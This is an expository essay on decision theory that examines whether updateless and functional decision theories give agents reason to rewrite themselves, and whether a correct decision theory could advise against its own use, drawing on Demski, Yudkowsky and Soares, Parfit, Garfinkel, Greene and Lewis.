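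## Are updateless and functional decision theories stable themselves?

An updateless agent acts as it would have committed to acting in advance, so it should have no reason to rewrite itself. This was much of the theory's appeal, but for about fifteen years nobody published a proof. In the 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski still called the claim a conjecture and doubted that it holds for agents with realistic beliefs. A year later, Demski and colleagues gave the first proofs of versions of the claim, for highly idealized agents.

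Earlier research on this kind of self-trust, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent would have to prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent therefore can't prove in general that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on that observation.

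### Rewriting as one act among others

In their model, an observation includes everything the agent remembers. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in certain ways to other observations. Each self-modifying act has a double that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, if a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the double is pretending to use the iron.

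Any policy that includes self-modification can be converted into one that doesn't. Replace each self-modifying act with its double, write the forced responses directly into the policy, and repeat until no self-modifying acts remain. The result is the effective policy. In the two-box example, the conversion looks like this:

| What the agent observes | Original policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
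| It is the afternoon before the prediction | Rewire itself to take one box | Pretend to rewire itself |
| The boxes are in front of it | Take both boxes | Take one box |

An agent's observable behavior is the same under either policy. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the conversion always ends in a single result, which rules out rewrites that trigger one another in an endless loop. They also assume that rewrites never fail.

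### UDT 1.1 has no reason to change

The theorem for UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, needs one further assumption. Policy Fairness requires that the agent assign the same expected utility to any two policies with the same effective policy. So rewiring itself and then taking one box has to be worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire itself and then taking one box. This holds if the predictor responds only to what the agent will do. The proof is short:

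1. Take any policy $\pi_m$ that includes a self-modifying act.
2. Its effective policy contains no self-modifying acts, so converting it again changes nothing. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy.
3. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. So $\pi_m$ can't be better than every policy that leaves the agent as it is, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

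CDT prefers to rewrite itself even though Newcomb's problem meets the fairness condition. On the afternoon before the problem, a CDT agent has to treat it as given that it will take both boxes the next day unless it rewrites itself. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its acts for both days together, so it can choose to take one box without rewriting itself.

The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification. A UDT 1.1 agent might be indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself, and might then rewrite itself. The theorem therefore shows that the agent is reflectively consistent, but not that it is reflectively stable in the strict sense.

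The proof also doesn't depend on how the agent calculates expected utility. Son-of-CDT, which pays in Retro Blackmail, would pass the same test if it assigned equal value to policies that share an effective policy.

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied for another reason. They want to know when an agent at one time can trust itself at another, meaning that it wouldn't prefer to modify its later self if it could. In UDT 1.1, a single maximization chooses the agent's whole policy, so there is no separate later decision to trust, even if the agent repeats the calculation at each step. A powerful agent also couldn't realistically work out its response to every possible observation in advance. They therefore adopt what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean Principle, which requires a theory of self-trust to allow for agents that can't predict exactly what their later selves will do.

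### UDT 1.0 has to trust itself

UDT 1.0 chooses a response to one observation at a time and can remain uncertain about its other responses. This makes it a better model of trust, but it also gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself in some cases. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, somebody erases its memory of doing so, and it then chooses again. It knows each time whether this is the first or second choice. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If its prior makes it 90% confident that it will press red the second time, its options at the first choice are worth:

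- press red: 0.9 × 5 = \$4.50
- press green: 0.1 × 10 = \$1
- press green and rewire itself to press green again: \$10

An agent in the button game would prefer to modify itself. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in that policy, taken singly, must also look at least as good as the act the agent would actually perform. The button game violates this because pressing green twice is the best policy, but pressing green looks worse at each step.

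Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, the proof for UDT 1.0 is short. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying act to every ordinary one. By Policy Fairness, its actual policy and its effective policy are equally good overall. By Policy Coordination, the ordinary act in the effective policy must then look at least as good to the agent as the self-modifying act, which contradicts the supposition.

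Demski and colleagues call this trust the result of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They wanted the agent to reach that conclusion by reasoning about how it decides. Their next theorem replaces the two assumptions with five:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying act changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force it to modify itself again.
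- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying act is worth as much as its harmless double would be if the agent's policy already included the forced response.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent may not know which act is the second member of that pair, but it must expect at least as much from "whichever act that is" as the best pair is actually worth.
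- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the act that looks best for the second observation on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it needn't know what that will be.

The proof compares a series of expected utilities, all calculated from the prior. The model does not represent time explicitly, but it is easiest to think of the other observation as coming later.

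| Expected utility of | Compared with the row above | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring now, which forces a particular act later | | |
| Pretending to rewire now, if the policy already includes that later act | Equal | Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness |
| The best pair of an ordinary act now and any act later | At least as high | It is the best of all such pairs |
| The best ordinary act now, if the later act is whichever one belongs to the best pair | At least as high | Faith in Joint Argmax |
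| The best ordinary act now, if the later act is whatever UDT 1.0 recommends | Equal | Action Coordination |
| The best ordinary act now | Equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

Rewiring is therefore never better than the best ordinary act. The agent can conclude this without predicting its later act, because it knows how it will choose that act and expects the method to work.

The argument depends mostly on Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination. Demski and colleagues compare the first to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they consider it close to a violation of the Vingean Principle. An agent without this faith could easily want to rewrite itself. Suppose it has already found an act that it values at 9, but expects a utility of only 8 if it leaves the choice open, because it expects to miscalculate later. It would then prefer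 to force itself to perform that act.

Action Coordination is the counterpart of Policy Coordination for pairs of acts rather than whole policies. It too excludes the button game, where red looks best alone but green belongs to the best pair. An earlier version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, requires that learning one of the agent's responses would never change which other response is best. It reaches the stronger conclusion that rewiring is no better than pretending to rewire.

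The limit of one changed response is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that one could relax it, though perhaps not completely for an agent that has to learn from experience. Such an agent will never have seen all the consequences of a modification that permanently changes infinitely many responses.

### Environments that punish a theory

No theorem of this kind could cover every environment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who pays \$1,000,000 only to agents that follow EDT. An FDT agent that expected to meet this mind reader would have good reason to become an EDT agent first. One can invent a similar mind reader to give followers of any other theory a reason to switch. Only theories that ignore such incentives are immune, such as a rule of never changing oneself, whatever the consequences.

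Demski and colleagues think it is fair for an environment to punish agents for walking east, because the agents can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python. Policy Fairness captures this distinction by making only outward behavior matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower informal test, on which the outcome may depend only on the agent's behavior in the problem at hand. Suppose a mind reader rewards agents today if they would take both boxes in some future Newcomb's problem. This is unfair by their test, but it satisfies Policy Fairness because the reward depends on what the agent would do. An updateless agent that took this mind reader into account from the start wouldn't need to rewrite itself, because it would take both boxes if the reward was large enough.

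A game that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote is a problem even for the narrower test. In the game, someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. The original agent always loses, while agents with other theories may win. The game seems unfair, although it penalizes only acts. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of itself, but they have no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

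Ordinary limits on prediction can also violate Policy Fairness. Suppose a predictor can read a line of code that fixes an agent's choice, but can't follow a long expected utility calculation. An updateless agent might do better by replacing the calculation with that line, even if both would lead it to take one box. Pretending to add the line wouldn't help, because the predictor reads the code. The theorems also leave out any computing time the agent could save by fixing its answer in advance.

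### Would FDT change itself?

When Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT reflectively stable in fair problems, they mean that they know of no counterexample. Whether the theory conditions on observations affects its stability. Their main formula doesn't, but one formula in their treatment of the transparent boxes conditions on the box being full.

In their version, a predictor with 99% accuracy fills the box only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. If the agent takes both boxes whenever it sees an empty one, the two readings give these expected values:

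| | Take one box on seeing it full | Take both on seeing it full |
|---|---|---|
| Without conditioning on the full box | \$990,010 | \$11,000 |
| Conditioning on the full box | \$1,000,000 | \$1,001,000 |

The calculation that follows their formula allows for the 1% chance that the predictor errs and the agent sees an empty box, so it matches the first row. The extra condition looks like a mistake. An agent that took it literally would take both boxes, and beforehand it would pay up to \$979,010 to rewrite itself.

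A less obvious problem is that FDT's stability depends on which probabilities the agent uses. When Yudkowsky and Soares introduce all three theories, they allow an agent's model of the world to be a probability distribution already updated on its observations. If an FDT agent updated its model on seeing the full box, it would be back in the second row. To be stable, it has to keep using a fixed set of earlier probabilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how early these should be.

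The 2025 theorems concern UDT with conditional probabilities, so they don't directly apply to FDT. But the argument for UDT 1.1 carries over to the policy-selecting version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, if the agent's model gives equal value to policies with the same effective policy. This depends on how the agent works out what depends on its decision procedure, and FDT has no general method for doing so.

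Their published formula selects single acts, so it can leave an agent stuck choosing the red button, with a reason to rewire itself. They expect this trouble only in problems with several agents, but the button game seems to need only one agent at two different times.

### Beliefs too poor to defer to

All of these results depend on judging a policy by the agent's prior. In a textbook problem, the prior describes the situation, such as a fair coin and an honest Omega. A real agent would have to start with much vaguer beliefs and learn what situation it was in. It would also have to learn some things by reasoning. For example, Omega could replace the coin with a distant binary digit of pi, which the agent initially considers equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the agent later calculates the digit, a fully updateless theory requires it to keep choosing as though either value were possible.

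Demski and colleagues consider this problem for agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before one can prove or refute them. The method makes an agent's beliefs harder to exploit as it thinks longer, but its early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that always acted on those early beliefs would be following an essentially arbitrary plan. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 essay, objects that such an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

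The essay also discusses how far back the agent should go. Some updateless theorists would choose a standpoint before the agent existed, since others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. From there, the agent would know only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason. A standpoint shortly after its creation seems safer, but then it isn't obvious why the agent shouldn't make its commitments at that time. The essay's answer is that no agent can think through every useful commitment at once.

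A variant of the counterfactual mugging shows how a theory might avoid deferring to poor beliefs without giving up updatelessness. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration, then tosses it once more to decide the outcome. As before, it asks for \$10 after tails and may pay \$100 after heads. (Demski and colleagues label the sides the other way round.)

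In one version, Omega pays after heads only if the agent would have paid after seeing the same demonstration and then tails. Let $t$ be the probability of tails in light of the demonstration. Paying is better than refusing when

$$100(1-t) - 10t > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } t < \frac{10}{11}$$

With this prior, the probability of tails after $n$ demonstration tosses that all land tails is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. So:

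| Demonstration | Probability of tails on the last toss | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tails in 8 tosses | 9/10 | \$1.00 |
| 9 tails in 9 tosses | 10/11 | \$0 |
| 10 tails in 10 tosses | 11/12 | −\$0.83 |

UDT 1.1 refuses after ten tails, as if it had updated on the demonstration. It still chooses the policy that is best under its original prior, but what it would do after one demonstration has no effect on its payoff after any other, so the best policy treats each demonstration separately.

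In another version, Omega ignores which demonstration occurred. After heads, it pays \$100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstrations it might have seen. Being willing to pay after ten tails now raises the chance of a reward whichever demonstration occurs. Since heads has an overall probability of one half, paying after a given demonstration adds that demonstration's probability times $50 - 10t$ to the agent's expected winnings. This is positive whatever $t$ is, so UDT 1.1 always pays.

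An updateless agent therefore acts on what it has learned unless it sees an advantage in doing otherwise. Demski and colleagues want the agent to treat what it learns by thinking the same way, so that bad early beliefs would seldom matter. But it is hard to say what the agent observes when it thinks. They propose treating its entire list of beliefs as the observation, but a description of that list is too large for the agent to have given it a probability in advance.

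Sam Eisenstat has suggested a way to extend the agent's probabilities to such descriptions, so that each change of mind counts as an ordinary update on what its new beliefs are. But the rules allow some poor solutions. For example, the agent could be certain that its beliefs would never change, so that any change would be an event it had given zero probability. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would give a better theorem for UDT 1.0, but they haven't proved one.

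### The price of learning

Demski's 2024 essay gives an example in which refusing to learn looks costly. Omega asks for \$100 because a coin landed tails, and says it would have paid \$10,000 after heads if the agent was disposed to pay. Omega then repeats the offer every week forever, always based on the same toss. The sums are those in Nesov's original game, so under the prior, a policy of paying is worth an expected \$4,950 a week, and UDT pays every time. After two years the agent has given away \$10,400, although it knew all along that the coin had landed tails.

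A broad prior makes matters worse. Suppose the agent initially thought it equally likely to end up on Earth or in "Lizard World", where lizards reward agents whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. In the smaller version of the game, where the mugging is worth \$45, the agent will refuse it whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than that. Living on Earth for decades without meeting a lizard doesn't change this. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but an updateless agent with a broad prior may spend its life acting on incentives from worlds it doesn't live in.

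Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent follows UDT, but with a prior that it updates after a delay, so it eventually takes every fact into account. It could still pay in a single counterfactual mugging, but it would eventually stop paying in the weekly one. The agent would also no longer be stable. If it knew before the toss that it would update on the coin after a year, it would want to bind itself to keep paying after that, because every later week would still look worth \$4,950.

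One could instead keep UDT and use a prior that gives little weight to worlds like the lizards'. Demski imagines a critic replying that if such worlds are possible, ignoring them is a delusion. He answers that we are unsure which prior to endorse. If we were building an updateless machine and had narrowed our prior down to two candidates, we would want the machine to find out which was right and use it, rather than compromise between the two forever.

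A defender of UDT could also argue that the prior measures how much the agent cares about each possible world, not how likely it thinks each world is to be actual. We can't tell from an updateless agent's choices which of these the prior measures. Suppose an agent gave heads a probability of 1/11 instead of 1/2, but cared ten times as much about what happened after heads. In the original mugging, paying would then score 1/11 × 1,000 − 10/11 × 10 ≈ 82 instead of 45. Every other policy's score would change in the same proportion, so the agent would behave as before. If the prior measures how much the agent cares, paying Omega each week is no mistake, but evidence also can't show that the prior is wrong.

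This bears on why an updateless agent should maximize expected utility. Many arguments for doing so rely on the claim that an agent's separate choices will otherwise work against one another, as in a money pump. But an agent that chooses one policy for its whole existence makes only one choice, so it has no separate choices that could conflict. Its individual acts may still seem incoherent when considered alone, such as handing over \$10 for nothing even though it wants money.

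The objection doesn't refute expected utility theory, since one can still require an agent's preferences among hypothetical policies to be coherent, but it means that an updateless theorist needs a different argument for that requirement. The stability of UDT 1.1 doesn't depend on such an argument, because the proof works for any ranking of policies that treats those with the same effective policy as equally good.

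### Possibilities the prior left out

Updating can only shift probability among possibilities that an agent has already thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a new one. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. Her payoff is −10 if both dare, −1 if she swerves while the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves. She plans to dare whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. The predictor dares. Alice then thinks for the first time of the possibility that some predictors are crazy and dare no matter what.

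A "closed-minded" updateless agent sticks to the old plan. An "open-minded" one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about, and follows the policy that this prior favors. Let $c$ be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned to the predictor being crazy. Judged from the start, always daring is worth $-10c$, and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1. If she is open-minded, she swerves whenever $c$ is above 1/10.

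The LessWrong discussion *open minded updatelessness* points out that even if Alice had known in general that she might have overlooked something, she would still have had to decide what to do once she became aware of the specific hypothesis.

Open-mindedness can leave Alice open to exploitation. A sane predictor can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares. She then gets −1, although the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its plan only when doing so can't expose it to such exploitation. If $c$ is 0.3, that agent keeps daring, for an expected payoff of −3 by its revised prior, when it could have had −1 by swerving. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and do what is best by its revised prior, and they prefer the agent that swerves.

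They leave open whether an open-minded agent would stay that way. They think it would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness took more computation, if it expected open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or values that it doesn't now endorse, or if others responded differently to a closed-minded agent, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate. This last condition violates Policy Fairness, and it could easily arise when agents are trying to predict one another.

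Such agents also have a reason to commit before they have thought much. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay that Macé and colleagues quote, observes that in a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. If you first learn what the other driver will do, your choice may come to depend on theirs, and they can exploit that.

Suppose two updateless agents each start out 95% confident that the other will give way to a committed opponent. Committing to dare then has an expected payoff of 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, which is better than the −1 from planning to give way. Both agents commit and get −10. Even as they collide, neither wants to rewrite itself, because each still judges its policy by its prior, under which committing had the higher expected payoff.

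## Can a correct decision theory advise against its own use?

Researchers designed UDT and FDT so that an agent following either theory would have no reason to replace it. This is an advantage over CDT only if a correct theory couldn't advise against its own use, and some philosophers think it could. The idea is familiar from ethics, but its best-known defense also covers theories of rationality.

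### Parfit on theories that make their followers worse off

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person's one supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible. Trying to achieve this aim can make a person's life go worse. Sometimes this happens through incompetence, as with a thief who steals whenever it seems safe but keeps getting caught. Parfit sets such cases aside because the fault lies with the thief. He focuses on people who never choose an option that is worse for them but would still be better off with a different disposition.

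His example of a better disposition is Kate's. She is a writer who sometimes chooses what is worse for her. Her strongest desire is to write the best books she can, which makes her work rewarding but also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. If a good life is a happy one, Kate is best off with a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own interests.

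Parfit's discussion also includes the hitchhiker who is left in the desert because he would not pay on arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares use this case against CDT, but Parfit argues that such cases are no objection to the Self-interest Theory. Under this theory, people should aim to live well, and being rational is not a separate aim. If another disposition would improve their lives, they should acquire it. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient stays and dies, the advice was still good. Similarly, an agent that could have rewritten itself before Newcomb's predictor arrived, but didn't, has ignored what CDT recommended.

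Parfit then asks whether an acceptable theory can tell people to make themselves act irrationally. In an example based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work, a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. The robber will probably kill the whole family even if he gets the gold, because they could identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He reels around the room, inviting the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber's best option is to flee. On any plausible theory, taking the drug was rational, although much of what the man does while drugged is irrational.

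This is a problem for Pettigrew's argument that a correct theory must permit its own use. Pettigrew finds it hard to see how using a theory that always gives the right verdicts could be irrational. But it would be irrational for this man to keep using one, because the robber could exploit his sanity. Pettigrew's argument works when the value of using a theory is just the value of the options it picks, but here the man's state of mind affects the robber before the man picks anything.

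The robbery is less of a problem for functional decision theorists. If the robber responds to madness itself, the case violates the fairness assumption they already accept. If he responds only to the man's refusal to open the safe, they can say that a sane man should have refused too.

An earlier version of Parfit's coconut case is harder for functional theorists to dismiss. A man on a desert island is the slave of someone who will blow them both up if he disobeys. He frees himself by becoming convinced that it is always rational to ignore threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then his former master forgets this and demands a coconut. The man refuses, and both die. The master cared only about what the man would do, so the case seems fair. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to acquire the belief, but that the belief was false and the refusal irrational. A functional theorist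 can answer that refusing was part of the best policy if such lapses are rare enough, but many people will share Parfit's verdict.

Parfit also denies that a theory's advice to believe a rival is evidence for the rival. His reasoning, applied to CDT, is that if CDT is true, any theory on which one-boxing is rational once the boxes are closed must be false. If CDT is false, its recommendations don't support anything. Either way, CDT's advice to become a one-boxer doesn't show that one-boxing is rational.

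This blocks an argument *for* FDT, but the argument from reflective stability is meant to show only that CDT is wrong. Its proponents can assume that CDT is true and try to derive a contradiction. Anyone who resists the argument has to deny that a correct theory must recommend itself, and Parfit does deny this. He calls a theory self-effacing if it tells everyone to stop believing it, and says that a theory's aim, if we pretend it has one, is "not to be believed, but to be true". He allows that we may hope the best theory would tell us to believe it, since otherwise the truth would be "depressingly convoluted", but he thinks we can't assume this.

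He makes a possible exception for morality. If people construct morality together, an acceptable moral theory may have to be one that everyone could openly accept, and a self-effacing theory would fail that condition. The same could be true of rationality. A decision theory that tells agents to stop consulting it looks defective if it is meant as a guide for them, but there may be nothing wrong with it if it states a fact about which choices are rational.

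### Criteria and procedures

Moral philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Utilitarianism, as a criterion, is the claim that an act is right if no alternative would produce more happiness on balance. The matching procedure is to estimate how much happiness each available act would produce and perform the best one. A utilitarian can consistently advise against this procedure. For example, someone who sees a child drowning should jump in without stopping to estimate.

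In 2019, the researcher Ben Garfinkel applied this distinction to CDT in an exchange with Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Garfinkel says that philosophers who defend CDT are usually claiming that a rational decision must cause the largest expected increase in value, not recommending that anyone run CDT as an algorithm. By CDT's own criterion, running a different algorithm will often have better effects. So one can consistently hold that CDT is true and that nobody should run it.

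Garfinkel is sympathetic to CDT but doesn't think people should build machines that always act on it, and knows a few others who hold both views. Garfinkel expects most proposed criteria to lead to the same choice about what to build, because a builder who accepts any of them will usually want a machine that takes one box.

The kind of agent one should build can still differ from the kind one should become. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between twin machines, CDT recommends that their designer make them cooperate, but it recommends that a twin already running defect.

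Bensinger denies that functional decision theorists care only about algorithms. On this account, MIRI studied decision theory mainly to understand good reasoning, not to choose a theory to program into a machine. FDT is called "functional" because it concerns which choice an agent makes in each situation, however the agent arrives at it. FDT therefore competes directly with CDT as a criterion.

Bensinger also thinks that CDT's self-rejection is more thorough than the utilitarian analogy suggests. A utilitarian adopts rules of thumb to serve utilitarian ends, but a CDT agent can't treat one-boxing as that kind of rule. It has to give up CDT even as its standard for choosing rules, or it will go on doing badly by CDT's standards. The result is son-of-CDT, which Bensinger considers an ugly hybrid that has lost what made CDT attractive. Bensinger also counts it against CDT that other theories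 don't need the ability to modify themselves to do well.

Garfinkel replies that the elegance of a procedure has little to do with whether the criterion that recommends it is true. Laid out in steps, the argument against CDT is:

1. Agents that run CDT get less expected utility over their lifetimes than agents that run certain other procedures.
2. Agents should run whichever procedure gets them the most expected utility over their lifetimes.
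3. So agents should not run CDT.
4. If agents should not run a procedure, the matching criterion is false.
5. So CDT is not the true criterion.

Someone who accepts the first three steps can reject the fourth without contradiction. Garfinkel grants that step 4 has some intuitive appeal, and that CDT's self-effacement is therefore some evidence against CDT. But Garfinkel gives more weight to the principle that it is never rational to do what will definitely make things worse, and UDT violates that principle.

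The distinction therefore answers the charge that CDT contradicts itself, but it doesn't settle how much self-effacement should count against a theory. That may depend on why the theory is self-effacing.

### Does CDT efface itself for the reasons utilitarianism does?

Utilitarians have several reasons for not always trying to calculate what is best. For example, calculation takes time, and people make mistakes, often in their own favor. Parfit points out that someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that killing them would be for the best. It is therefore better if people are strongly disposed not to kill, even when they believe that killing would do some good.

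Neither of these reasons explains why CDT agents would reject CDT. A CDT agent that calculated instantly and without error would still want to rewrite itself before meeting Newcomb's predictor. Rules of thumb help a utilitarian do more of what is right by utilitarian standards, but a one-boxing rule makes an agent do something wrong by CDT's standards every time it faces the boxes.

Parfit gives another reason, closer to the case of CDT. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people. If everyone always tried to do the most good, they would rarely act on these desires, and the world might be worse even if nobody chose the worse of two acts. So a consequentialist mother, Clare, should keep loving her child, although this will sometimes lead her to help the child when she could do more good for a stranger. Parfit calls such acts "blameless wrongdoing".

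According to CDT, Newcomb's problem has the same form. Taking both boxes gains the agent \$1,000. The agent misses out on the million because, at the time of the prediction, it was an agent that would take both.

Clare's love is valuable for many reasons besides the choices in which she favors her child over a stranger, and Kate's desire is valuable because it makes her work rewarding. If Kate could keep the desire and stop overworking, she would be better off still. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, responds only to how many boxes it expects the agent to take, so the agent can't keep the benefit of a one-boxing disposition while taking both boxes unless the predictor makes a mistake. The agent loses money because of CDT's verdict about the boxes, and it would lose just as much if it reached that verdict by any other method.

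Utilitarianism can have this problem too. People may dislike the way utilitarians think, even when it leads to the same acts, as a patient might resent a friend who visits only after calculating the benefits. Or they may object to what they expect a utilitarian to do. Suppose a utilitarian stranded in the desert promises a driver \$1,000 for a ride to the city. The driver can see that, once there, the utilitarian would decide that a charity could do more good with the money. The driver leaves because of what utilitarianism would recommend in the city, so utilitarianism would advise this hitchhiker to become someone who keeps promises.

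So the analogy between utilitarianism and CDT works for cases of trust and threats, but not for the familiar cases where calculation is unreliable or takes too much effort. Someone who accepts that utilitarianism can be self-effacing, but only because people are bad at applying it, hasn't yet accepted anything that helps defend CDT.

Parfit suggests that such a failure might refute a theory if the bad effects come from doing what the theory tells us to do, but not if they come from some separate fact about reality. His example of a separate fact is Satan, who knows which theory is best and ensures that believing it has bad effects by its own standards. Satan would do this to any theory, so his interference doesn't cast doubt on the one he picks.

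Newcomb's predictor is less hostile than Satan, since it lets anyone get the million by predictably taking one box. Causal theorists deny that the loss comes from doing what CDT recommends, because taking both boxes doesn't cause the opaque box to be empty, while functional theorists say that it does, because the prediction depends on what CDT recommends. Both sides therefore reach the answer they started with when they apply Parfit's test.

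Parfit doubts that consequentialism would require *everyone* to abandon it, because then nobody would notice when the replacement beliefs began to do harm. As a precaution, a few people should go on believing it and keep the evidence needed to undo the change. A CDT agent can't take the same precaution. If it kept CDT to review its new rule, CDT would recommend going back to two-boxing as soon as the boxes were closed. A good predictor would foresee this and leave the opaque box empty.

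### Judging theories by their results

The objection that CDT fails by its own standard is newer than the objection that its followers end up poor. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* gives Lewis's answer to the older objection, which is that two-boxers never had a choice about getting a million. There was no million to be had when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis quotes Gibbard and Harper, who conclude that a good enough predictor can arrange rich rewards for irrationality.

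Lewis then concludes that one-boxers don't have to accept this moral. He shows that there can be no reversed problem, in which the predictor puts a million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT.

| Suppose that EDT | Chance of the million, given one box | Chance of the million, given both | What EDT then recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
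| Forbids taking one box | About 1 | About 0 | One box |
| Forbids taking both | About 0 | About 1 | Both |
| Is indifferent | About 0 | About 0 | Both |

Evidentialists can't consistently suppose that an irrational choice is predictably better rewarded, because expecting a choice to come with riches makes it rational by their standards. They can therefore deny that this ever happens, while causal theorists can still say that it does. Lewis calls this a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

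Lewis's proof concerns what an agent expects at the time of choice. The day before it faces two transparent boxes, an EDT agent already expects its choice to leave it poor. Evidentialists can avoid Lewis's charge at the time of choice, but they can't claim that EDT agents never foresee this result.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects to the claim that the predictor rewards people *for* being irrational. The predictor rewards them for a predicted choice of one box, whether or not that choice is irrational. Greene thinks causal theorists should drop this excuse and accept that rational agents end up worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares add that "this problem rewards irrationality" may explain why a theory with known flaws does well in an isolated case. EDT, for example, recommends taking one box, but it also recommends giving up harmless smoking in the smoking lesion problem.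 FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking, so a critic needs an independent reason to call it irrational.

Greene proposes treating decision theory as an experimental science. Pharmacists find the best drug by varying the treatment, holding other factors fixed and measuring the outcome, not by deriving it from axioms. Decision theorists can do the same in thought experiments, where the description of the problem determines the outcome. Greene borrows an example from Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Game theory, as usually understood, gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and picking at random wins half the time. People do much better in practice, because a large majority say "heads". Schelling thought that whatever rule works best in such a game is a rational rule, however one explains its success.

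On Greene's view, people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they are running different experiments:

| What the experiment varies | What it holds fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| The act | Only what the act is no evidence about | One box | Both boxes | Don't smoke, unless a defense like Eells's works |
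| The decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

Greene recommends the last experiment. Greene thinks it would be odd if agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck did worse because they were more rational, and therefore takes the rational act to be the one recommended by the most successful theory. This removes the gap between criterion and procedure that Garfinkel's defense of CDT depends on. According to a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the volume containing Greene's chapter, most of the other contributors take the orthodox view that rationality applies first to choices rather than to dispositions to choose.

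Greene requires that the agents in an experiment have beliefs that match the true chances and unlimited power to calculate, and that the rewards satisfy the fairness assumption. Dropping the fairness assumption would be like letting someone "refute" a good flu drug by poisoning every patient who received it.

The experiment also needs a starting point, and Greene starts it when the agent could first have adopted a decision theory, counting the effects from then on. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, one-boxers will still be richer, but Greene doesn't credit their theory because it had no influence on the prediction. The difference in wealth then reflects whatever process produced the agents. So even a standard based on success can have a cut-off date, much as son-of-CDT does.

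Greene uses the same approach to criticize Meacham's cohesive decision theory, in its causal version. Under this theory, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do before it had any evidence. Without evidence, the agent doesn't know whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem has already made its prediction. If the predictor is almost perfect, an agent that binds itself to take one box gains about \$1,000,000 if the prediction is still to come, and loses \$1,000 either way. The agent should therefore bind itself only if it thinks there is more than about a 0.001 chance that the prediction is still to come, and it is hard to say what that chance should be for an agent with no evidence.

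Weatherson raises a more general difficulty for arguments from riches. In the game with the coin and the demon, a chooser who announces "Up" after heads gets 400 if the demon guesses wrong. If that payoff is $x$ instead, an EDT agent still averages 42, and an agent that always says "Up" averages $(108 + x)/4$. The second agent is richer if $x$ is above 60 and poorer if it is below. But the two agents differ only in what they do after tails, when $x$ is no longer a possible payoff. Judging their rationality by their results therefore makes the verdict depend on a number that neither would consider when their choices differ. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't use the argument from riches, but leaves open whether theories like FDT can.

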